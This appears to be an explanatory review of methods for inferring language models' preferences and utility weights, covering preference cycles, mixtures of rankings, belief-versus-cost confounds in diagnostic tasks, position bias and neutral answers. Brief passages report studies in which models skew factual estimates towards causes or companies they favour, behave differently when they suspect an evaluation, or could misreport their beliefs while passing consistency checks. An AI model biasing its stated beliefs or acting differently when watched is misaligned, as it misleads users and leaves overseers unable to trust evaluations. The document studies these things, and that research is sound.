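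The results are easier to reconcile with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they first appear. Three outcomes drawn at random, such as a kayak, a carbon tax and an asteroid, usually differ so much in value that choices among them are unlikely to form a cycle. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so comparing them is a harder test of consistency. The inconsistencies may not matter much for ranking very different outcomes, but they matter more for estimating utility weights, which measure how choices respond to gradual changes in one feature.

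### Several rankings in one language model

A language model's preferences can also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. Suppose an AI answers each question from one of three rankings, picked at random with equal probability: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The best-fitting logit model gives all three options the same utility, so researchers would conclude that the AI is indifferent, although every answer came from a strict ranking. The same kind of cycle can occur in elections, where one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

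Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight language models. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings and both orders of every pair, with randomly assigned labels.

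They first tested whether any single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. If each item has one utility and the noise has the same distribution for every item, an AI that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Every language model broke this rule on every task, more often and by more than sampling error could explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

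Breaking the rule does not rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A and B have means of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 0.01, while C has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. A then beats B almost every time but beats C only 69 per cent of the time, which breaks the rule even though the outcomes have a single ranking. A full cycle like GPT-OSS's is stronger evidence against the model. The outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time in a Thurstonian model, so no choice of variances can produce a cycle.

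Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In this model, each answer comes from one ranking, picked with a fixed probability, and follows either the logit rule or, some of the time, a coin toss. They summarised each fit by its effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking supplies all the answers and 2 if two rankings supply half each. For the moral dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.6 for human answers to similar dilemmas. In the fit to the human answers, the ranking with the most weight (59 per cent) favoured children and pregnant women, while another (26 per cent) favoured doctors and executives. Utilities fitted to the pooled answers would not show this disagreement.

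In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, where the fitted mixtures tended to contain several rankings.

The factual tasks show that separate rankings need not be separate sets of values. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, rankings with a combined weight of 41 per cent placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities, and the ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. The mixture model cannot distinguish this confusion about Denver from a conflict of values. A mixture also does not explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B broke the consistency rule on the moral dilemmas even though the fit found only one ranking there. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the highest counts are the least certain. Chawla and colleagues add that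 noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture.

A fitted utility weight may be an average that describes none of the answers a user receives. If an AI's weight on waiting time is 0 in half its answers and 2 in the other half, the fitted weight will be somewhere in between. A hospital that used the AI once would get advice based on a weight of either 0 or 2.

### Judgements made on a user's behalf

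Some researchers ask a language model for amounts of money directly instead of inferring them from choices. This removes the need for a choice rule, but the amounts must still be consistent with each other. Suppose a language model estimates that a user would pay at most $300 for a flight offered at $220, and at most $380 for another offered at $260. The first flight would leave the user $80 better off and the second $120, so the price of the second could rise by $40 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model gives $90 when asked how much that price could rise, no single set of values for the two flights fits all its answers.

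Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models both kinds of question. They wrote nine descriptions of users' preferences, three each for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and asked 300 questions 15 times each. In their analysis, they gave every item its own value and assumed nothing about how features combine. They did assume that a dollar is worth the same at every price, which might not hold for a user on a tight budget.

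None of the six language models was consistent with one set of values across all nine descriptions. Five failed the statistical test of consistency for every description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels, so its fewer failures don't show that it was more consistent. Its answers probably varied more between repetitions, which makes real inconsistency harder to detect.

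The two kinds of question often gave different results. The difference was statistically reliable in 42 to 88 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the language model. In 2 to 12 per cent, the preferred offer reliably changed with the kind of question. Ford and colleagues also compared a direct question about two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through an intermediate offer. These differences were generally smaller, and their frequency ranged from 6 per cent of comparisons for Qwen to 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

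The language models were estimating what someone else would pay, so their inconsistencies do not show that their own preferences are inconsistent. A person with consistent tastes could still guess badly at a stranger's. The inconsistencies do show that the estimates do not come from one stable account of the user's values, and that systems built on the two kinds of question may recommend different purchases. People also tend to give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, so an accurate imitation of a user might be inconsistent too. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison.

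Consistent answers would have been equally ambiguous, since they could reflect a good understanding of the user. The hotel study has the same ambiguity because its language models chose rooms for a user.

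## When the AI's beliefs or options differ from those assumed

If researchers are wrong about an AI's beliefs, they will also be wrong about its utility weights. In the diagnosis example, they inferred a cost ratio of 4 because the AI switched to "ill" at a reported probability of 0.2. If the AI acts on a probability of 0.4 when it reports 0.2, the true ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

The inferred ratio equals the odds against illness at the point where the AI switches. Those odds are 4 to 1 at a probability of 0.2 and 1.5 to 1 at 0.4. If the AI reports different odds from those it acts on, the inferred ratio will therefore be wrong by the same factor.

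### Fitting costs to four diagnostic tasks

In their diagnostic study, Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Besides the two tasks based on real patient records, they used cases from probabilistic models that clinicians had built for feverish children and crying infants.

For each diagnosis, the researchers asked the language model whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first question as deferring.

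The best choice given the fitted costs and reported probabilities matched the actual choice in 75 per cent of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 73 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Both match rates were higher than Llama's but lower than that of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. High match rates can be misleading, because an AI that always defers would match perfectly if the fitted cost of deferring was low enough, and several of the fitted deferral costs were close to zero. When asked for their cost ratios, all four language models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave to missed cases than to false alarms.

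The researchers also repeated the diagnostic questions with the language model's own reported probability added to the prompt. A model already acting on this number should have made the same choices, but the fitted cost ratios changed substantially, the models became more decisive, and the match rates rose to between 85 and 100 per cent. The choices alone fit two explanations. The models may have been acting on other probabilities until then, or a number in the prompt may make a case look easier to decide, which would change the weight on deferring.

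### Changing costs and beliefs one at a time

If beliefs and weights are separate parts of an AI's decisions, researchers should be able to change one and predict the effect. Yamin and colleagues tried this with both beliefs and weights.

They first added a set of costs to the prompt. They calculated how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by switching from the fitted costs to the stated ones while keeping the same beliefs, and compared this with the language model's actual gain. They measured both gains as the percentage reduction in total cost, using the stated costs and the patients' true conditions. The correlation between the two gains was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they replaced the stated costs with costs refitted to the language model's new decisions. Much of the original error therefore came from language models adopting the stated costs imperfectly. The fitted ratios usually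 moved towards the target, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way, most often those of DeepSeek R1.

In the next test, the prompt included the true probability of illness. This time the prediction replaced the reported beliefs but kept the original costs, and it failed, with a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains. Refitting the costs raised the correlation to 0.75.

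The two higher correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers refitted the costs to the same decisions whose effects they were explaining. The correlations show that some set of costs describes the decisions under each prompt fairly well, but not that anyone could have predicted those costs in advance.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that giving a language model a probability also changes its effective preferences, so that it acts as if deferring had become more costly relative to mistakes. But a wrong assumption about the model's beliefs could produce the same pattern. Suppose an AI's true cost ratio is always 1.5, and it acts on a probability of 0.4 when it reports 0.2. Under the plain prompt, it switches at a reported probability of 0.2, so researchers infer a ratio of 4. When the prompt states the probability, the AI uses that number and switches at 0.4, so they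 infer 1.5. The AI's weights seem to have changed, but the prompt changed only its beliefs. The failed prediction is good evidence that costs fitted under one prompt can't simply be combined with new beliefs under another, but it doesn't show whether the costs or the beliefs changed.

### Checks on the reported probabilities

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could have distorted their cost ratios. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average changed the median ratios under the plain prompt by at most 2.5 per cent. Replacing single reports with the average of five changed them by less than 2 per cent. These checks suggest that random errors matter little, since they largely cancel out, but they don't test for systematic errors, such as an AI always reporting half the probability it acts on.

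A third check added the costs of mistakes to the prompt that asked for the probability. The resulting reports typically differed from the plain ones by 0.11 to 0.22, while repeated plain reports varied by 0.09 to 0.11. The median difference in the ratio of missed cases to false alarms was between 0.12 and 0.20 for three of the language models, and 0.59 for Llama. This check tests for a systematic shift between the two kinds of report, but both could still differ from the probability behind the decision.

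*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares an AI's reports with its decisions, using two conditions that hold for a wide class of nearly rational agents whatever their utility weights. The first is that the report should contain all the information the AI has about a patient's condition that affects its decision. If the AI reports the same probability of illness for two patients but says "ill" more often for the one who is ill, it has information that is missing from the report. The second is that as the reported probability rises, the AI's choices should shift towards the actions that are better when the patient is ill.

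All 16 combinations of language model and task failed the first condition, most by a small margin. Knowing the decision as well as the report reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six showed no clear violation, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

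Neither condition would reveal the error in the opening example. Halving every probability loses no information and leaves the patients in the same order, so an AI that consistently did this would pass both tests while its inferred cost ratio was far too high. The paper warns that an AI could also pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. A similar limit applies to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which found that language models' decisions about taking on paid tasks were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The analysis assumed only that the models preferred more profit to less, which left much of the utility function unspecified.

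Researchers can get more information by telling the AI which weights to use. If the prompt says to answer "ill" above 20 per cent, an AI that acts on twice the probability it reports will switch to "ill" at a reported 10 per cent. Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected data of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions stated the same decision rule in three ways, as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two kinds of mistake, or as a bet.

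GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three language models whose thresholds were plotted, switched between acting and not acting close to the instructed threshold under all three wordings. Weaker models were further off, and often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet. The probabilities that the strongest language models report therefore seem close to the ones that guide their decisions, at least when the prompt spells out a rule. An AI given no rule may not calculate a probability at all.

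In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues also gave language models cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and then inferred the ratios from the models' decisions. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instructions closely over most of this range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed. They may have only partly adopted the costs, or they may have reported less extreme probabilities than the ones they acted on.

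Asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations creates another difficulty, because the belief reported in one may differ from the belief behind the decision in the other. Smolin and Wilder had two language models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Such differences matter less when averaging over many cases than when explaining one decision. In the main experiment, for the best language models, a single reported probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

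### Beliefs that depend on the stakes

The usual method assumes that an AI system's beliefs stay fixed when the costs of mistakes change. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that this assumption fails badly for six small language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, from the evidence alone. Then they added the costs of mistakes to the same evidence and asked for a probability and a decision in one answer.

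The evidence had not changed, so the probability should have stayed the same, but under the plainest prompts it moved by 0.16 to 0.24 after the researchers allowed for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability given in the same answer. Training on consistent examples greatly reduced both problems. Larger language models are more coherent, so these figures are probably too high for the systems that most studies of utility weights examine.

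In larger models, the AI's values can bias its stated beliefs. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so a model that ignored the donation would land on the good side about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58 per cent of the time. In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company.

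If something similar happens in diagnosis, researchers can make the opposite error and mistake part of an AI's weights for its beliefs. Suppose an AI has a cost ratio of 4 and so acts once its probability of illness reaches 0.2, but it reports that probability as 0.4 because it is concerned about missing an illness. It will seem to switch at 0.4, and researchers will infer a ratio of 1.5. The fitted weights then understate its concern about missed cases, because part of that concern is in the reported probability. Yamin and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving costs and decisions out of the question about probability, although a question about heart disease may still suggest the stakes.

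### Preference questions read as news

Researchers also assume that the AI knows what its answer is supposed to bring about. The commenter who reran Mazeika and colleagues' code suspected that language models were treating the options as news about events outside their control. GPT-4o mini sometimes chose $30 for itself over one person being saved from a terminal illness. Its stated reason was that the money would benefit it directly, while the other option gave too little context about how saving a life would affect the wider world. The explanation gave no sign that the model thought taking the money would leave the person to die.

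News of an event is worth less if the event is already expected. Suppose an AI gives an event a utility of U and already believes with probability P that it will happen. If the event tells it nothing else about the world, learning that it has happened adds

(1 − P) × U.

An AI might value a life at $1 million but be 99.999 per cent sure that someone, somewhere, will be saved from a terminal illness today. The news that this has happened is then worth only $10 to it, so it prefers $30 to the news. Researchers who think the AI is choosing between a life and $30 will conclude that it values a life at less than $30.

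Good news can also imply something bad. The commenter gave the example of a person saved from malaria. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, this is good news. In the United States, it might mean there has been an outbreak. An AI that values both lives equally could therefore prefer the Nigerian news, and its fitted exchange rate would make it appear to value American lives less.

The $30 answer is weak evidence by itself. When Mazeika tried the same question, GPT-4o mini chose the life more than 95 per cent of the time. The commenter's repeated runs varied from about 60 per cent for the money to about 90 per cent for the life. Sums of money also ended up near the bottom of the fitted ranking. Mazeika added that people everywhere die of terminal illnesses, so the actual questions, unlike the malaria example, give little information about a particular country. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved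 much closer to 1 when each option stated who would die as a result, which is better evidence for the news reading.

### An AI that suspects a test

An AI may believe that nobody will be treated or turned away because of its answer, since it is probably taking a test. Its choices then depend partly on what it thinks matters in tests. Suppose it gives a missed case four times the weight of a false alarm with real patients, but expects a grader to count both mistakes equally. If it thinks the probability of a test is q, and a false alarm costs 1 in either situation, its effective cost ratio is

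4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q.

This ratio is 2.5 when q is 0.5, and 1.3 when q is 0.9. Researchers who assume the AI takes every case as real would infer one of these lower ratios and so misjudge how it treats patients in a hospital.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion of this kind changes answers. When Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the prompt was an evaluation, the donation influenced the estimates less on average. This might be because a donation that will never happen gives a model no reason to shift its estimate, or because the model was trying to look unbiased to a grader. Under the first explanation, the note would change the model's belief about the stakes but not its values.

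Researchers can't rely on an AI to say when it suspects a test. For the donation task, Betley and colleagues first examined the reasoning of open-weight models and summaries of the reasoning of closed models. Only the open-weight models called the prompt a test there, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so about 5 per cent of the time in its full reasoning. Other systems mention testing much more often. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said it suspected a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

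More realistic questions may make the AI less likely to suspect a test, but they can also affect its choices in other ways. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with detailed decisions, such as whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop or a traditional one. It takes no position on whether language models treat either as real. It also points out that the added detail may justify a different attitude to risk, so a change in the choices would not show that the AI had stopped suspecting a test.

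### Options the AI did not have

A choice is evidence about an agent's preferences only relative to the options the agent rejected. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when an observer is wrong about what those options were. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper is about robots that learn from people, but people studying an AI could make the same mistake.

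The researchers simulated people who showed a robot how to cross a grid containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, and the robot used the Boltzmann rule to infer the rewards, sometimes assuming the wrong set of routes. The researchers measured regret, the true reward lost by planning with rewards inferred from the wrong set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help. The table gives the average regret over 24 simulations of each kind of error.

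| Best route | Assumed set compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Contains only some of the real routes | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Contains all the real routes and some extra ones | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Omits some real routes and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only in the assumed set | Contains all the real routes and some extra ones | 0.23 |
| Only in the assumed set | Omits some real routes and adds others | 2.06 |

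The median regret was zero for every kind of error because the robot often still chose an equally good route. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7.

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one if the person would pick the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person always picks the same route and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. Researchers studying an AI can't be sure the second condition holds, because they may consistently overlook the same kind of option.

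The disasters occurred when the person's choice was the worst route in the assumed set, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. A travel assistant could mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose it prefers low prices, but its search tool returns only flights at $300 and $400, and it books the one at $300. The researchers think it could choose between flights at $100, $200 and $300. They assume that each extra $100 either lowers or raises the assistant's utility by 1. With a noise scale of 1, the booking favours a preference for high prices by 7.4 to 1. If the researchers knew the real options, it would favour a preference for low prices by 2.7 to 1.

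Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst errors less likely. If the researchers add the $400 flight to their list but keep the two cheap ones, the odds that the assistant likes high prices fall from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1, but still favor the wrong conclusion. A long list doesn't help enough when it includes good options that the agent never considered. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also rejected a route that avoided the lava. That extra route caused a regret of 0.67.

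A missing option is easier to notice, provided the researchers keep the answers that don't fit their list. Suppose a diagnostic AI says "not ill" when the probability of illness is below 0.1, defers between 0.1 and 0.5, and says "ill" above 0.5. Researchers who discard the deferrals know only that its threshold for choosing between the two diagnoses lies somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so a missed case could cost anywhere from 1 to 9 times as much as a false alarm. If they include deferring as an option with a fixed cost, the switch at 0.5 shows that deferring costs half as much as a false alarm. The switch at 0.1 shows that deferring costs a tenth as much as a missed case, so a missed case costs 5 times as much as a false alarm.

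## When the assumed choice rule is wrong

A random utility model, such as the logit or the Thurstonian model, divides an AI's choices into preferences and noise. Chawla and colleagues point out that any such model assumes the preferences are coherent, so it counts every inconsistency as noise. The models also assume that the noise favours neither option and cancels out over many answers. But an AI may depart from its utilities in a consistent direction, for example by tending to pick the first option, planning only one step ahead or refusing certain questions. Collecting more answers won't cancel these errors, and some of the error ends up in the weights.

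Temperature adds randomness only after a language model has scored "A" and "B", so Buchanan and Foster treat any gap between the scores and the fitted utilities as a sign that the utility model is wrong. They also tested the logit rule's prediction that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. They had language models choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third that was worse than both. GPT-4o's average result corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of 5.6, and Llama 3.1 8B's to a factor of 1.2. The order of preference stayed fairly stable while the strength of preference changed. Weights fitted to choices between two options may therefore be poor predictors of choices among three or more.

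### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

When asked to choose between two outcomes labeled "A" and "B", some language models answer "A" in both orders of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues average the answers over both orders, so such a pair of answers counts as an even split. In an appendix, they argue that this is correct because language models use a fixed letter to express indifference when they have to choose.

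When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. Each language model favoured the same letter across most of its uncertain pairs ("A" for GPT-4o, "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Utilities fitted to answers averaged across both orders predicted other choices much better.

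Mazeika and colleagues added the appendix after critics pointed out online that the order of the options sometimes affected choices more than the outcomes did. This meant that the preferences might be weak, or that the order might be obscuring them. A commenter who reran the published code suggested treating the favoured position as another good and estimating its utility, and expected it to be worth many dollars or lives. The commenter later agreed that the indifference explanation made a lot of sense.

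Averaging an AI's choices over both presentation orders can understate its preferences if position bias adds to the log odds. Suppose an AI prefers x to y by 1 on the logit scale, and listing an option first adds 3 to its log odds of being chosen. When x comes first, its log odds are 1 + 3 = 4, a probability of 0.982. When x comes second, they are 1 − 3 = −2, a probability of 0.119. The average probability is 0.55, compared with 0.73 without the bias, and implies a utility difference of about 0.2 instead of 1.

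The average is still above one half, and with enough answers it always favours the option the AI prefers. Averaging would therefore improve predictions even if position bias were hiding real preferences, so the better predictions don't show that the AI is indifferent. In small samples, the average may not favour the preferred option. With ten answers in each order, as Mazeika and colleagues collected, this AI's answers would split exactly evenly about 30 per cent of the time and favour y about 5 per cent of the time.

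The car example doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose an AI's preference for M dollars over a car is 10 × ln(M/2,500), and a bias towards answering "A" adds 5.5 to whichever option has that label. At $3,000, the AI prefers the money by 1.8, so without the bias it would take the money 86 per cent of the time. With the bias, it answers "A" at least 97 per cent of the time in both orders. In either order, it nearly always takes the money at $10,000 and takes the car at least 97 per cent of the time at $1,000. GPT-4o behaved in the same way, but the AI in this example is not indifferent at $3,000.

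The two explanations can produce identical choice probabilities. Suppose another AI also prefers x by 1, but its comparison varies with the noise that the logit rule assumes. Whenever the result lies between −3 and 3, the AI treats the options as equal and answers "A", the first option. If x comes first, the AI picks it unless the result is below −3, which gives a probability of 0.982. If x comes second, the AI picks it only when the result is above 3, which gives 0.119. An AI with a position bias of 3 has the same two probabilities, so no number of forced choices could distinguish them. Averaging over the two orders gives an estimated preference of 0.2 for both AIs, although the true preference is 1. Averaging therefore makes a weak preference look much like indifference, though it represents exact indifference correctly.

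### How averaging distorts the weights

The table shows the utility difference that researchers would infer from the averaged probabilities, given unlimited answers.

| True difference | Inferred, with a position bias of 1 | Inferred, with a position bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 1.86 |

Averaging shrinks weak preferences the most. With a bias of 3, a preference that is actually four times as strong as another appears nine times as strong. The shrinkage is therefore greatest for pairs with similar estimated utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm favoured.

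If the position bias varies between questions, the inferred weights shrink unevenly. Suppose the AI that schedules hospital staff gives an hour of patients' waiting and an hour of nurses' overtime a weight of 1 each. Its position bias is 3 in questions about waiting and 1 in questions about overtime. The averaged answers to questions about a one-hour difference then imply weights of 0.2 for waiting and 0.8 for overtime, so the AI appears to weight overtime four times as heavily as waiting.

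Position bias varies widely. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used a language model to compare political statements, found a bias of 3.6 percentage points towards the second statement in one study and almost none in another. The effect on the results was small, since scores from the two presentation orders had a correlation of 0.982. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), language models chose between texts written by people and texts written by other language models. Position decided between 8 and 84 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the test, with a median of 40 per cent.

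The distortion would matter less if the bias faded as the options grew further apart in value, and some evidence suggests it does. When Buchanan and Foster offered language models two identical portfolios, Qwen 3 14B almost always chose the first, a bias equivalent to roughly 12 percentage points of expected return at its fitted weights. This would overwhelm many real preferences if it applied to every choice, but Buchanan and Foster report that position bias appeared only when the portfolios were identical or nearly so, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' view.

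Researchers can avoid the distortion by averaging log odds instead of probabilities. In the first example, the log odds of choosing x are 4 and −2, and their average is 1, the true difference. Buchanan and Foster use this correction for language models whose internal scores they can read. The correction works even if the bias differs between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. Without access to the scores, researchers need many answers to estimate the log odds. If an AI picks x with a probability of 0.982, it will pick x every time in 83 per cent of tests with ten answers, and the estimated log odds will be infinite.

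The choice of average can matter a great deal. In one run, the forum commenter found that GPT-4o mini chose saving a life over receiving $30 only 32 per cent of the time when that option came first, but 99.999 per cent of the time when it came second. Averaging the two probabilities gives 66 per cent for saving the life, while averaging their log odds gives 99.5 per cent. These figures are unreliable because the commenter's runs disagreed.

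Another solution is to estimate the position bias along with the utilities, as Wang and colleagues did for choices between tasks. *DIAL* (2026) gives the condition for separating the two in a logit model of paired comparisons. If the only comparisons show x before y and y before z, a bias towards the first option looks exactly like utilities that fall by equal steps from x to z. Showing even one pair in both orders removes this ambiguity. However, a single bias term assumes that the bias is the same in every question.

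Temperature also affects how much averaging shrinks the estimate, because it divides both the utility difference and the bias. For the AI with a difference of 1 and a bias of 3, the estimate is 0.79 at a temperature of 3 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, even after the researchers multiply by the temperature. At zero, the AI always answers "A", so its answers reveal nothing about its preference. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and found that the mean utilities they fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but a correlation stays the same when every utility shrinks by the same factor.

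### Telling indifference from a hidden preference

Forced choices alone may not distinguish the two interpretations, but adding an "equal" option could. In the example above, the AI that treats close options as equal would choose that option 86 per cent of the time. The AI with a pure position bias would have no reason to choose it and would keep answering "A".

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare pairs of summaries of 200 science articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. When the language models had to choose, they picked the same position after the two summaries were swapped, and so reversed their choice, for 24 to 53 per cent of the pairs. Adding an "equal" option reduced these reversals in seven of the eight combinations of language model and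 layout, so some of the reversals probably reflected indifference.

But overall inconsistency rose in six of the eight, because the language models often answered "equal" in one order and picked a summary in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 answered "equal" for only one of 2,400 pairs, although position had decided a third of its forced choices in one layout and over half in the other. Either it was not indifferent or it does not express indifference by answering "equal".

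The similarity between summaries is further, though weak, evidence against the view that picking the same position twice under forced choice means indifference. Pairs that a language model called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, noticeably higher than the 0.865 for pairs where it picked a summary both times, whether or not it picked the same one. If picking the same position twice also meant "equal", the pairs that drew such answers should be more alike too. Their similarity was 0.876, barely above the 0.868 for pairs where the same summary won in both orders. This evidence is weak because two summaries can be equally good without being similar. Judging summaries may also differ from choosing between outcomes.

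Researchers can also change the conditions so that the bias shrinks and see whether a consistent choice appears. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine language models 18 dilemmas, presenting each one 20 times in each order of the options. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both orders, so on average it chose each option 50 per cent of the time. The team scored how strongly each model took sides, from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for always taking the same side.

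DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.06 and favoured the same letter in both orders of all 18 dilemmas. When the researchers let it reason first, it favoured the same letter in both orders of only four dilemmas, and its score rose to 0.63. Opus did this in eleven dilemmas when they ran it through Anthropic's subscription software, seven when they switched to direct access, and four when they also enabled reasoning. Its score rose from 0.34 to about 0.65, almost entirely because of the switch to direct access.

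An indifferent AI that answers at random would choose the same letter in both orders for about six dilemmas, so four is not evidence of a bias. The low scores under the original conditions therefore did not show that these two language models were neutral. But the preference may not have been there all along, since the reasoning or the different prompt may have created it, so Won and colleagues decline to call the later scores the true ones.

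Comparisons with other outcomes can also test whether GPT-4o values $3,000 and the car equally. If it does, it should choose the money over a holiday, a computer or a smaller sum as often as it chooses the car over them. If it consistently chooses the money more often, it is not exactly indifferent between the money and the car.

### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

Most studies of utility weights allow no neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the match between the values language models state and those their choices reveal. To rank 16 values, they asked 24 language models which value in each pair, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served some of these values. They counted each chosen action as a win for the values it served, and used the wins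 and losses to produce a second ranking.

When both the questions about stated values and the dilemmas forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. The researchers then allowed "equal" and "depends" in the questions about stated values, and between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral, depending on the language model. After they discarded these answers, the stated rankings matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

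Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices mix weak preferences with strong ones, and that discarding neutral answers to the abstract questions removes the weak preferences. In the dilemmas, many language models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. Some of these neutral answers may reflect position bias, because "equal" and "depends" were always options C and D.

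Discarding neutral answers is a modelling choice, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge, and it changes the inferred utility weights as well as the rankings. For example, the AI that prefers x by 1 and treats results between −3 and 3 as equal picks x 11.9 per cent of the time, y 1.8 per cent, and the neutral option otherwise. If the researchers discard the neutral answers, the odds of x over y imply a difference of 1.89, almost twice the true one. If they count each neutral answer as half a vote for x and half for y, the implied difference is 0.20.

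The error also depends on how readily the AI calls options equal. If it does so only between −1 and 1, discarding the neutral answers gives an estimate of 1.43, and splitting them gives 0.80. Suppose the hospital scheduler gives waiting and overtime equal weight, but has the wide range for waiting and the narrow one for overtime. Discarding its neutral answers would make waiting look 1.3 times as important as overtime, while splitting them would make overtime look four times as important as waiting.

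A model that includes the range of neutrality recovers the true utility difference. The log odds of picking x, against any other response, are the utility difference minus the limit of the range, or 1 − 3 = −2. For y they are −1 − 3 = −4. Half the gap between these two numbers is 1, the true difference, and their average with the sign reversed is 3, the limit. This model assumes that a neutral answer means the options are close in value. But an AI may answer "depends" because it strongly favours privacy in some situations and safety in others, in which case it would be wrong to treat the answer as indifference.

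Neutral answers may also be a trained habit. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers train language models to avoid value judgements, and that forced choices reveal leanings that open questions miss. Researchers could check this for each pair of options. If an AI answers "equal" but picks the same option in nearly all forced choices, in both orders and under several wordings, it probably has a leaning that its neutral answer hides. If its forced choices depend on the position of the options, they are not evidence of a leaning.

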